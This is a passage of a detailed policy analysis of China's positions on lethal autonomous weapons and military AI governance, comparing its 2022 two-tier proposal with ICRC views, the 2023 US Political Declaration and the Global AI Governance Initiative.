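
### What makes a weapon acceptable

China wrote that acceptable weapons "could have a high degree of autonomy, but are always under human control". It said this means that people can use the weapons in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way and suspend them at any time, and that the weapons comply with the basic principles of humanitarian law: distinction, proportionality and precaution.

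This is much closer to a definition of human control than anything in the 2021 paper, and the condition on suspension is firmer than the earlier call for "efforts". But it does not require a person to choose, approve or even see a target. Control here amounts to supervision by someone who can step in, which Mako calls an "on the loop" model, as opposed to one in which a person approves every strike. He also says China demands "meaningful human control", but the 2022 paper does not use that phrase, and China had rejected it as vague in 2016.

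The legal condition is the most demanding of the three, and it makes the explanation somewhat circular. Governments that press for human control usually see it as a way to keep attacks lawful. China made lawfulness part of what control means, so the concept gives an officer little guidance on how closely to watch a weapon to stay within the law.

China also left the checking to individual governments. It said countries should "decide on their own specific measures" according to their national situation, and could exchange experience through case studies and scenario workshops. It proposed no inspections or reporting requirements. It called for "comprehensive and systematic" training of the people who develop and use these weapons, whereas in 2021 it had called only for "necessary" training of operators. Additional Protocol I already obliges China to review the legality of new weapons, but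 Mako points out that China reveals very little about these reviews and that other major powers are similarly secretive.

### Three weapons put to the test

The criteria for banned and allowed weapons are not exact opposites, so a weapon can meet neither set. Three examples can be checked against both lists. The first is a ship's automatic missile defense, which fires at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it on. The second is a loitering drone, which circles over an area, picks a target and dives into it, but which its operator can call back. The third is the same drone after it has lost its radio link.

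| Condition in China's paper | Ship's missile defense | Drone with a working link | Drone without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| *For the ban:* lethal payload | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the entire task | No, the crew supervises | No, the operator supervises | Only since the link failed |
| No way to terminate it once started | No | No | Only since the link failed |
| Kills regardless of target | No | No | No |
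| Learns beyond human expectations | No | No | No |
| *For acceptance:* people can suspend it at any time | Yes, but perhaps too slowly | Yes, if recall also works in the final dive | No |
| Complies with humanitarian law | Usually, at sea | Depends on the sensors and the surroundings | Depends on the sensors and the surroundings |
| **Result** | Allowed | Allowed, if it meets both conditions above | No answer |

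China's text allows close-in missile defense weapons, even though the power to suspend one may be of little use. An interception takes seconds, so the weapon may already have fired by the time a sailor notices that it has picked the wrong aircraft. The United States told the GGE in March 2026 that LAWS include these "close-in weapon systems" and that states have used them for decades without legal controversy, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript.

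The drone with a working link would not be banned, because its operator can recall it. Whether it is acceptable depends on where it flies. Its sensors may reliably pick out tanks in an empty desert but do much worse in a town full of trucks and buses. In the town it could be neither acceptable nor unacceptable, because it would distinguish targets badly but would not kill regardless of target.

Once the link fails, nobody can suspend the drone, so it is no longer "always under human control". But it doesn't fall into the unacceptable class either, since it still searches for a particular kind of target and does not evolve. It is doubtful that it even has the feature of autonomy, because a person had control for part of the task. A government could argue that the two classes describe designs, and that this design includes a recall. Another could reply that "always" and "at any time" do not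 allow for a lost link. The text does not settle this. China mentioned "the confrontation on the modern battlefields" only as something countries should consider when they regulate. As in 2021, it did not ask that weapons break off an attack when they lose contact.

Older weapons fall into the same gap. One is the anti-tank round that delegates examined in 2018, whose submunitions seek out armored vehicles and cannot be stopped after release, but do not learn. Landmines are a clearer case. UNODA's *What are LAWS?* counts them among the weapons with autonomous functions. An ordinary antipersonnel mine is lethal, works without human control once laid, cannot be switched off, and explodes under whoever steps on it. It has four of the five features and lacks only evolution. China would probably answer that a mine is automatic rather than autonomous, a distinction it asked the GGE to draw, and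 other treaty rules already cover mines. Even so, the mine shows how much the fifth feature excludes.

### Is the banned class empty?

Critics object that China offered to ban something nobody would build, since no sensible army would want a weapon that it can't stop and that kills whoever is there, including its own soldiers. Kania made an early version of this argument in 2018, pointing out that a weapon would fall outside the definition if it had a failsafe for shutting it down or could tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. A ban might then be merely symbolic and, by implication, legitimize even fully autonomous weapons that lacked some of the five features.

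Kania also found a much broader definition in the Chinese army's dictionary of military terms. It defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, which describes the loitering drone well. The comparison is inexact because the entry dates from 2011 and defines a different term. But it shows that Chinese institutions could describe such weapons by their function when they were not discussing a ban.

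China's proposed ban is also open to a legal objection, because it would cover only a small part of what humanitarian law already forbids. The law prohibits indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks, so a device that kills regardless of target is unlawful even if it does not learn and people can stop it. A new treaty might still make the prohibition clearer and harder to evade, and China had argued in 2016 that national legal reviews were not enough.

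Qiao-Franco and Bode interviewed members of the Chinese delegation, who did not regard the definition as narrow or the class as empty. They thought rapid progress could soon make weapons with no human oversight a reality, especially in advanced countries such as the United States, according to a passage of the research reproduced in the online discussion *China's position on autonomous weapons*. This is a fair answer on autonomy, but it doesn't explain why such a weapon must also evolve and kill without regard to target before states may ban it.

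There is some historical support for banning weapons that hardly exist. According to the ICRC (2026), states adopted some of the most effective prohibitions before the weapon was in wide use. Its examples include the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the protocol on blinding lasers, which China chose as its own model. The parallel is imperfect because states might have bought blinding lasers, while it's hard to name a buyer for a weapon with all five of the features China specified. Armies were interested in blinding lasers in the 1990s, and a Chinese manufacturer was offering one for export in 1995.

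In the paper, China defended its position by arguing that states cannot agree on practical controls before they agree on a definition. Agreeing on a definition has been difficult. In March 2026, after more than a decade of talks, delegates were still arguing over single words. Switzerland warned that if the definition required a weapon to "identify" its targets, as well as select and engage them, the definition might exclude most of the systems under discussion. Austria wanted to delete "lethal", which Venezuela considered essential. A ban on everything that the United States calls LAWS would also have covered the missile defenses on states' own ships.

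But a broad definition need not lead to a broad ban. France told the same meeting that the definition determines only which weapons an instrument covers, not how it regulates them. Ireland added that a weapon can fit the definition without being prohibited. China had recognized this distinction in 2022, when it wrote that its two classes would not hamper further discussion of what LAWS are. The need for a definition explains why China wanted careful wording, but not why it set such a high threshold for a ban.

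Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden also proposed a two-tier structure in 2022. UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a survey by the UN's disarmament research institute, covers both their paper and China's. The seven countries wanted to ban systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. Few armies would want the banned systems either, so the same criticism applies to the European proposal. It applies less strongly because the European ban did not also require a weapon to learn or to kill indiscriminately.

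In May 2023 the GGE agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that are incapable of complying with humanitarian law, as Moyes (2023) reported in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*. He thought the outcome disappointing, and it does little more than restate existing law. But it rules out more weapons than China's five features do, because a single failing is enough to prohibit a weapon. For example, a drone that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer fails this test even if its operator can recall it at any moment.

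### How the Red Cross would divide them

Like China, the ICRC doesn't want to ban all autonomous weapons. ICRC official Laurent Gisel repeated this position in August 2026, according to Al-Monitor (2026), and an ICRC advocacy paper (2026) endorses a two-tier approach that it calls widely supported. The ICRC and China differ on which weapons to ban and who sets the limits for the rest.

Since May 2021 the ICRC has wanted to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon: unpredictable ones, whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. The ICRC would ban a weapon that fits either description, whereas China would ban only weapons that meet all of its conditions. The ICRC's unpredictability criterion overlaps with China's criterion of evolution, but a weapon that doesn't learn can still be unpredictable if its sensors are poor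 or its surroundings are confusing.

China's proposal has no counterpart to the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that attack people. China did urge the GGE to distinguish "anti-equipment" from "anti-personnel" weapons, but did not use that distinction in its own two classes. The ICRC repeated its reasons for the ban in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons attacked people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Civilians would be at risk, and the weapons would also have to recognize when a soldier is wounded, sick or trying to surrender. The ICRC also feared that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons.

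Besides international limits on duration, area and scale, the ICRC wants the permitted weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A bus carrying soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target, but it may be taking children home by the afternoon, and a weapon that has stored it as a target may not detect the change. The ICRC asked for this restriction and the ban on attacking people because the GGE's 2026 draft report contained neither. China, by contrast, would let each country choose its own measures.

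Under the ICRC's rules, the ship's missile defense stays legal because missiles are military by nature. A loitering drone that targets people is illegal even with a perfect radio link. One that targets tanks is legal within the limits. If its link fails, limits such as confining it to a small area for twenty minutes still restrict the harm it can do. Losing the link remains a problem, though, because the ICRC also wants people to be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

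### The ethics paper and later statements

China had suggested in the working paper that states might draw up ethical norms for autonomous weapons "as a priority". Four months later, on November 16, Li Song presented a position paper on the ethics of AI to the CCW's annual meeting (Xinhua, 2022). The paper covers AI in general and makes recommendations on regulation, research, use and international cooperation (China, 2022). Its only link to military matters is a reference to the 2021 position paper and that paper's call to observe national or regional ethical norms.

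The ethics paper calls on governments to require research and development organizations to "ensure that AI is always under the control of humans". Unlike the 2021 sentence, this one specifies who has to act. The paper also calls on developers to make AI gradually more traceable and predictable, and on users to understand its limitations and risks. These demands would be useful for weapons because they are close to the ICRC's concern with predictability, but China did not apply them to weapons or mention targets or the use of force. The paper therefore adds nothing to the two classes and does not explain what control means in combat.

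China has not published a revised definition since 2022. In November 2023 it said it would support a treaty against fully autonomous lethal weapons once states shared an understanding of the definition and conditions were ripe, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs again made its support for a treaty conditional on prior agreement about "working characterisations" and scope. A month later, China's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW did not name the 2022 paper with the five features among China's earlier contributions. Beijing may no longer have wished to emphasize the list, but the document dealt mostly with landmines and the CCW in general, and China did not explain the omission. Mako found the threshold unchanged in China's contributions to the GGE through 2025, and found no new Chinese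 working papers by early 2026.

The other governments meanwhile moved toward defining the weapons by function. The GGE's draft of December 2025 covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) leaves room to exclude some types of system later, but a weapon does not have to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to evolve to meet the definition. Missile defenses and loitering drones would both count, with or without a radio link, and states would decide separately which to prohibit.

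## 2023: the US Political Declaration and China's absence from it

On February 16, 2023, China endorsed a general statement on military AI at a summit in The Hague. At the same summit, the US State Department presented its own, more detailed text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which China has not endorsed. Because the two texts share a date, a place and much of their vocabulary, their differences can help explain why China endorsed only one.

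### The Hague call to action

The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit on February 15 and 16, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). Russia was absent because the organizers had not invited it after its invasion of Ukraine, according to Sterling's *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023).

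The REAIM call to action (2023) has 25 points, and in most of them the endorsers recognize, note or encourage something. They admitted they could not fully foresee the consequences of military AI. They observed that an army may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly and may cause accidental harm if it adopts AI too early. They invited states to draw up national frameworks and principles. They promised to work to ensure that humans "remain responsible and accountable for decisions", and they wanted human oversight of AI systems, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities".

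That last qualification allows for the possibility that a person may be too slow or too busy to oversee a machine, which China's papers do not discuss. But the call does not use the phrase "human control" or rule out any weapon. China had already demanded more in 2021, at least on paper, so it could endorse the call without changing any policy. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, told Reuters that the statement was too weak because states could build whatever they liked as long as they called it responsible.

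Reuters counted more than 60 countries endorsing the call. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), an article in an American journal of international law, put the number at 57, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse it. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) confirms that China did. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a news report from 2026, wrongly implies that China did not.

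Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, led its delegation. He opposed the pursuit of absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI, called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, and rejected "man-made barriers" in science and technology, according to Shine's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance*. These positions were close to those in the 2021 position paper. China endorsed the call to action even though it included neither his demand about military advantage nor his demand about barriers.

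### The declaration's ten measures

The United States based its declaration on rules it had already written for itself. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, NATO followed with similar ones in 2021, and in January 2023 the Pentagon updated its directive on autonomous weapons. The State Department turned these into guidelines for other governments. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state who presented them in The Hague, described the American approach as "responsible speed". The approach aims to make military AI safer and more lawful without forbidding it.

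The final version of the declaration, from November 2023, contains ten non-binding measures. Steene and Jenks (2023) published the text with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped to develop the declaration. According to their commentary, "military AI capabilities" covers far more than weapons, including intelligence analysis, advice to commanders and even payroll software.

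Under the declaration, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews," to ensure that they use military AI in line with their legal obligations. As Steene and Jenks read this phrase, training in the law of war or a procedure for reporting violations could also qualify. States should also consider how AI could help them protect civilians.

The Political Declaration says senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of military AI systems with "high-consequence applications". This measure is modeled on the Pentagon's existing two-stage review of certain autonomous weapons. It does not cover how soldiers use a system once it is deployed, which falls under the declaration's measures on law, care and training.

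Under the training measure, both the people who use AI and those who approve its use should understand a system well enough to make "context-informed judgments" and to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without thinking. An officer who repeatedly approved recommended targets without examining them would not meet this standard. This measure is the closest to meaningful human control, although it concerns what people know, not which decisions they must make.

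Under the declaration, each system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and states should test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. If a system continues to learn after deployment, states should check that this has not weakened critical safety features. The United States thus accepted self-learning weapons, provided that states check them. China's 2022 paper, by contrast, had listed learning beyond human expectations as one of five features of an unacceptable weapon.

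States should also have "appropriate safeguards" against failures. These might include the ability to detect unintended consequences and respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". Safeguards should be stricter where a failure could do more damage.

Under the remaining measures, states should implement the principles in their armed forces, exercise "appropriate care", minimize unintended bias, and document how they develop AI so that their own defense personnel can audit it. Steene and Jenks explain that the drafters wrote "unintended" because an army might deliberately build a preference for, say, language skills into software that screens candidates for promotion.

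### What changed between February and November

The February version of the declaration had twelve practices, reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. By November the United States had removed one, moved another into a list of commitments, and rewritten most of the rest.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
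| Nuclear weapons | Human "control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions on their use | No mention |
| Human judgment | "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "appropriate care" |
| Deactivation | States should design systems so that they can be disengaged or deactivated | Deactivation is one example of a safeguard |
| Senior oversight | "all" systems with high-consequence applications | The same systems, without the word "all" |
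| Openness | States should publish their principles | States will release "appropriate information" on how they implement the measures |
| Exports | Further talks should consider how to apply the practices to exports of military AI | No mention |
| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce it |

The declaration's nuclear sentence used the same words as a working paper that the United States, Britain and France had written for the August 2022 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A country could let software sort radar data about a possible attack and still comply with the sentence, provided that people remained in control of the critical steps. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* therefore went too far in February 2023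 when it interpreted the sentence as a call to keep AI out of nuclear decisions entirely.

*The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), an article from the American think tank CNAS, confirms that the nuclear norms were removed and urges Washington to seek agreement on them again. It doesn't give a reason for the removal. The norms may have made it harder to recruit states without nuclear weapons. Austria, for example, endorsed the declaration but also belongs to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and might have disliked a text that treated their use as a sovereign decision. This is a guess, but the new version did attract endorsers, whereas no state besides the United States had publicly endorsed the old one.

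The nuclear sentence was also the only place where the February version required "human control". The closest phrase remaining in the November version was "a responsible human chain of command and control", which resembles the GGE's 2019 principles. This phrase concerns who is in charge and accountable, and does not require anyone to be able to direct or stop a weapon.

In the new version, the United States dropped its preferred phrase, "human judgment", from the measure on care. Sterling reported that Human Rights Watch had challenged the United States in February to define "appropriate" levels of judgment. Without the phrase, that question no longer arises, but it remains unanswered. An official of the campaign Stop Killer Robots had called even the February text the most backward position that any state had taken in years.

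### From no endorsers to 54

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements on November 1, 2023, during a visit to Britain. Thirty-one countries had endorsed the declaration, according to Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support*. By the formal launch on November 13, the declaration had support from 45 countries besides the United States, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. China was "notably absent", according to Wang's South China Morning Post report, *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*.

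A week later, 47 states, including the United States, had endorsed the declaration, according to Vergun (2023), *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (Akin Gump, 2024) records 54 by the time the endorsing states held their first plenary meeting in March 2024. More than half of the endorsers were European, but the list also included Libya and the Dominican Republic. At the plenary, they planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

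The United States has since lost interest in this kind of diplomacy. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), a paper from a University of Pennsylvania institute, describes a rapid shift from multilateral leadership under President Biden to a more isolationist approach under President Trump. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* refers to the capacity-building work "previously done" under the declaration and suggests that the REAIM summits could take on some of it. The wording implies that the work has stopped or faded, but not that the United States has formally withdrawn. In February 2026, the United States declined to endorse the A Coruña declaration.

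### Side by side with China's 2021 paper

The final US text and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's 2021 paper overlap most in their advice on running a weapons program and least on relations between states.

| Subject | China, 2021 | Political Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | New weapons should comply with international humanitarian law | Use should comply; legal reviews are one way to ensure it |
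| Human role | Weapons "must be under human control" | People should exercise "appropriate care" |
| Stopping a system | Efforts to ensure "human suspension at any time" | Safeguards such as deactivation if a system behaves in unintended ways |
| Responsibility | Humans bear final responsibility | Accountability within a human chain of command |
| Training | "necessary training for operators" | Users and approvers should understand a system's limits |
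| Testing | No explicit requirement | Rigorous testing throughout a system's life |
| Military advantage | No pursuit of "absolute military advantage" | No mention |
| Access to technology | Removal of "man-made barriers" | No mention |
| Who makes the rules | All states, in "a universal international regime" | The endorsing states, who may revise or add measures |

The two governments agreed that the law of war applies, that people are accountable for what machines do, and that operators need training. The American text is more practical on most of these points. For example, its training measure specifies a purpose and a common mistake to avoid. China's paper has no counterpart to the American measures on testing, well-defined uses or review by senior officials, beyond general calls for reliability, risk assessment and "tiered" regulation.

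However, China used the stronger language on human control. A government could comply with all ten American measures and still field a weapon that chooses and attacks targets with nobody watching, as long as it had reviewed, tested and documented the weapon and trained its users. Taken literally, the Chinese sentence would not allow this. The American commitment is weaker but easier to check, because an outsider can ask whether a legal review or a test took place. Human control is much harder to check without an agreed definition.

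The Chinese and American clauses on deactivation differ in two ways, although deactivation looks like the clearest point of agreement. China wanted a person to be able to suspend a weapon at any time, for any reason. The American safeguard responds only to "unintended behavior", and no human has to operate it. Steene and Jenks give the example of space rockets with automatic systems that detect a fault and destroy the rocket faster than a person could. If a drone loses contact and starts to drift toward a village, an automatic cutoff may work when a human command cannot reach it. But if the drone is working perfectly and its commander learns that the soldiers below want to surrender, a fault detector would not stop the attack. The commander would need to be able to suspend the drone, as China proposed.

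The declaration omits the subjects of China's complaints against the United States. Washington was trying to keep its military lead and had no reason to renounce it. According to Steene and Jenks, one of the declaration's stated goals was to preserve states' right to self-defense and their ability to develop military AI. China's paper had made a similar allowance for defense.

The disagreement over who makes the rules is partly about procedure. The endorsing states discuss the measures among themselves, may refine them or add new ones, and then try to persuade other countries, rather than first seeking consensus among all countries. Jenkins said in The Hague that the United States was open to any country interested in joining. China could have joined and argued for changes as an endorsing state, but it would have had to accept the American text first.

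### No official reason

In its main statements on military AI in 2023, China did not explain why it stayed out of the Political Declaration. Reporters at the Foreign Ministry's press conferences on February 16 and 17 asked repeatedly about the Chinese balloon that the United States had shot down that month, but not about the summit or the declaration. They did not raise the subject on November 14 either, the day after the launch, when much of the interest was in President Xi Jinping's coming meeting with President Biden.

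The closest China came to addressing the declaration was on November 30, when a reporter asked the Defense Ministry for China's position on news that it and the United States might agree to limit the unsupervised military use of AI. According to the ministry's transcript, the spokesman, Wu Qian, referred to the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi had announced in October and to China's papers for the UN. He repeated several demands from the 2021 paper, including human control, but did not mention the declaration.

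Chinese diplomats made general statements that were consistent with refusing to join the declaration but did not explain the refusal. Tan's speech in The Hague is the best example. In July, ambassador Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council that AI needed human control and that developing countries should have equal access to it, according to a summary of *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023). In state media, CGTN's *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023) reported the American proposal without adding criticism of its own, although it repeated the objections of Dorsey and Human Rights Watch.

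Chinese scholars were more direct. In *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a March 2023 Tsinghua University report that discusses the Hague summit, Zhu and Su argued that the United States was using the language of "responsible AI" to gain influence over international rules. They accused Washington of building small circles that exclude China, citing its AI cooperation with NATO, with the Five Eyes intelligence partners, and with Japan, India and Australia. They also suspected that technologically strong states wanted to secure their lead before anyone agreed to limit the weapons themselves. Zhu and Su do not name the declaration, so their report shows how some Chinese experts saw American rule-making but not why the government did not join the declaration. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 also attacked exclusive rules in general terms.

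### Testing the explanations

Outside observers have had to infer China's motives. According to Wang's report, analysts believe China prefers multilateral discussions to limits on its military options. This view combines an explanation about the forum with one about weapons, and others are possible. A good explanation has to account for both China's endorsement of the Hague call on the day the declaration appeared and its absence in November, after the United States had removed several phrases that Beijing might have disliked.

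The forum alone cannot explain China's absence. China endorsed the Hague call, which also came from a summit outside the UN, and Tan called the UN the main channel, not the only one. On November 1 and 2, China also joined the United States and Britain in a declaration at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, as reported in Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023). That declaration was not about military AI, so it is a weaker comparison than the Hague call, but both show that China was willing to endorse a statement drafted outside the UN, even alongside the United States.

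Chinese anger over chip restrictions does not explain why China endorsed the Hague call but not the US declaration. Washington restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The Dutch government, which hosted the summit, was about to limit exports of chipmaking machines. China still endorsed the Hague call, which did nothing about export controls. The February version of the US declaration mentioned exports of military AI, and China might have feared that this would lead to a suppliers' club, but the November version dropped the passage. Tan later criticized export controls and the monopolization of high-end chips in an article for Huanqiu, though he was writing about AI and the ban on chemical weapons.

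China had also rejected "human judgment" as a vague concept in 2016. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that, according to the White House in 2024, China had refused to commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans. The phrase "human judgment" or the language on nuclear decisions could have been an obstacle in February, but the measures that other countries endorsed in November contained neither, so these two issues cannot explain why China remained outside.

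Freedom to develop weapons explains China's absence better if it means freedom to choose its own procedures rather than freedom from legal limits. States that endorse the declaration promise to implement its measures, which include senior oversight, testing and documentation, and other governments could then ask whether they had done so. In 2022, China wanted each country to decide on its own measures for autonomous weapons. Avoiding legal limits is a weak explanation because the declaration is not binding and prohibits no weapon, and the United States endorsed it while planning large fleets of autonomous systems. China's own sentence on human control is also more restrictive on its face than the declaration.

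For the same reason, transparency may have mattered more than the mild wording suggests. The declaration does not let foreigners inspect anything, and Steene and Jenks stress that the audits are for a state's own defense personnel. Each state also decides what information about implementation is "appropriate" to release. Still, a government that endorses the declaration promises to release something, whereas the Hague call only promoted exchanges of good practice. During the Hague summit, a senior Pentagon official complained to the news site Defense One that China and Russia had not publicly described their procedures for making military AI safe. Zhu and Su, who quote the remark, called it unfair, because a country with more technology and combat experience will naturally write such rules sooner. In saying so, they more or less conceded that China had less to publish. If China had endorsed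 the declaration, it would have invited the same complaint about a promise it had made.

The sequence of events fits well with the explanation that China stayed out because the United States wrote the declaration. The Netherlands and South Korea presented the Hague call as the joint product of a summit, and China endorsed it. The United States based the declaration on Pentagon policy, gathered support from its allies, and led the group that would develop it further. Joining would have meant telling China's army to implement principles written by its main rival, in a year that began with the balloon dispute. But American authorship cannot explain China's later refusals in Seoul and A Coruña, where the United States was not the host. The United States also declined the A Coruña text.

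The comparison with the Hague call is also limited because the declaration differed in two ways: it was American, and it asked governments to carry out specific measures and report on them. China may have objected to either or both. Without a statement from Beijing, the most defensible inference is that China would endorse general language about responsibility but did not want to answer to a group led by Washington for how its military applied that language.

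## October 2023: the Global AI Governance Initiative

China published the Global AI Governance Initiative, a general text on AI, two weeks before the first governments endorsed the American declaration. President Xi Jinping announced it on October 18, 2023, at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, according to *Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2023) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The forum brings together countries that take part in China's program of building infrastructure abroad. The initiative was one of several offers to these countries in science and technology. Xi also promised to raise the number of joint laboratories with them to 100 within five years, according to China's State Council.

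On the same day, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson listed the initiative's "core components" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). They include equality between countries, risk testing, a UN institution and help for developing countries, but not military AI or human control.

In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) asked the UN Secretary-General to circulate the text, and the UN issued it on October 30 as document A/78/565. Member states routinely have letters circulated this way without a vote, so the document number does not make the initiative a UN decision. Zhang chose five agenda items under which to circulate it: technology for sustainable development, science and innovation, information security, cybercrime, and the treaty banning biological weapons. None concerned conventional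 weapons, although the First Committee was considering its first resolution on autonomous weapons that month.

### Human control in one passage, armies in another

The initiative has a short introduction and eleven recommendations. Military AI comes up in the third recommendation and human control in the fifth, and the text does not connect them.

The fifth recommendation is about testing and risk. The English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) says that "R&D entities" should make AI more explainable and predictable and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The Chinese original has the same subject, 研发主体, but no word for "should", which the translators added. In the 2022 ethics paper, China had asked governments to impose this duty on developers, but the 2023 initiative addresses developers directly.

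Developers can build in a stop command, limit what a system will attack and test how it behaves when a sensor fails. These measures are only what Moyes called "control by design". Once an army has bought a drone, the army, not the maker, decides where to send it, how many drones one operator has to watch, and whether anyone looks at the target. The sentence does not exempt weapons, since arms manufacturers are developers too. But a manufacturer could comply by giving a drone a recall button, and the army could then fly it where no radio signal reaches.

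The sentence also does not require a person to decide on the use of force. A drone that attacked every truck in a valley exactly as programmed could comply with it, as it could with the 2021 clause on control.

In the initiative, China devoted one sentence to military AI, calling on all countries, "especially major countries", to adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" to developing and using AI in the military field. The sentence follows one about terrorists and criminals misusing AI, and it mentions neither weapons nor control. The 2021 position paper had paired the same stock phrase with more specific appeals, such as not seeking absolute military advantage, but the initiative contains none of these. It calls for respect for "relevant international laws" in developing AI generally, but does not name the law of war. Compliance would also be very hard to check, since a government can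 describe itself as prudent while fielding almost any weapon.

Citing the initiative as a rule that weapons must stay under human control therefore combines the subject of one passage with the demand in another. The right source for that rule is the 2021 paper or a later military text that repeats it. China's submission to the UN in April 2025, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), cites the initiative only for the prudent and responsible attitude and states the demand for control over weapons separately. AGORA's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the initiative as applying mainly to the private sector rather than to government.

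### Did China extend the weapons rule to all AI?

On a contrary reading, China extended the demand it had made about weapons in 2021 to all AI. The fifth recommendation makes no exception for military AI. If all AI must remain under human control, that includes the AI in a missile, so China did not need to mention missiles separately.

Some evidence supports this. The initiative reuses much of the 2021 paper's vocabulary, including tiered regulation and the objection to "ideological lines". One sentence in the Chinese introduction begins with 我们重申 ("we reaffirm"), where the English has "We call on", so China apparently saw some continuity with its earlier positions. In November 2023 the Defense Ministry's spokesman mentioned the initiative and human control of weapons in the same answer. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department lists the initiative next to the 2025 military submission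 on its web page, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*. A government white paper on global governance, which CGTN published in English in June 2026, describes the initiative and, a paragraph later, calls for weapon systems to "remain under human control at all times".

Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In the introduction, China "reaffirmed" only the exchange of information and technology. The arms control department's page also lists a plan for training people in developing countries, so a text listed there isn't necessarily about weapons. In the white paper, the demand about weapons is a proposal by China, not part of the initiative. When Ambassador Shen Jian repeated the demand at UN talks on military AI in June 2026, he cited a different text, Xi's broader Global Governance Initiative, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses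 UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

As the contrary reading holds, the initiative does not weaken the 2021 paper. China has not withdrawn that paper, and nothing in the initiative supports exempting armies from human control. But reading "all AI" to include weapons creates a duty only for the people who develop them. It doesn't add the 2021 paper's call for humans to be able to suspend a weapon at any time, or its clause on who bears responsibility.

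### "People-centered"

The first recommendation calls for a "people-centered approach in developing AI". The Chinese phrase is 以人为本, *yi ren wei ben*, literally "to take people as the root". *Ren* can mean a person, people or human beings, and translators have not rendered it consistently. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, used "people-centered" for AI in general and "human-centered" for military AI. Shen's Chinese text has the usual 以人为本 in the military passage, so the change in English wording does not indicate a separate principle. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, a 2026 newsletter article, uses both English versions in one paragraph of a translated Chinese statement.

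The phrase appears in the *Guanzi*, an ancient Chinese work on statecraft, which advises rulers that the people are the root of the state and that the state is secure if the root is in order. The Communist Party revived it in 2003 under Hu Jintao, who made it the core of his "scientific outlook on development", which was meant to correct the pursuit of growth above all else. Xi prefers a similar slogan, 以人民为中心, which puts "the people" (*renmin*) at the center. *Renmin* is a more political word than *ren* and refers to the people as a body. Official translators render both slogans as "people-centered". The 2026 white paper draws on the same tradition when it lists the belief that "the people are the foundation of the state" among the sources of China's ideas on global governance.

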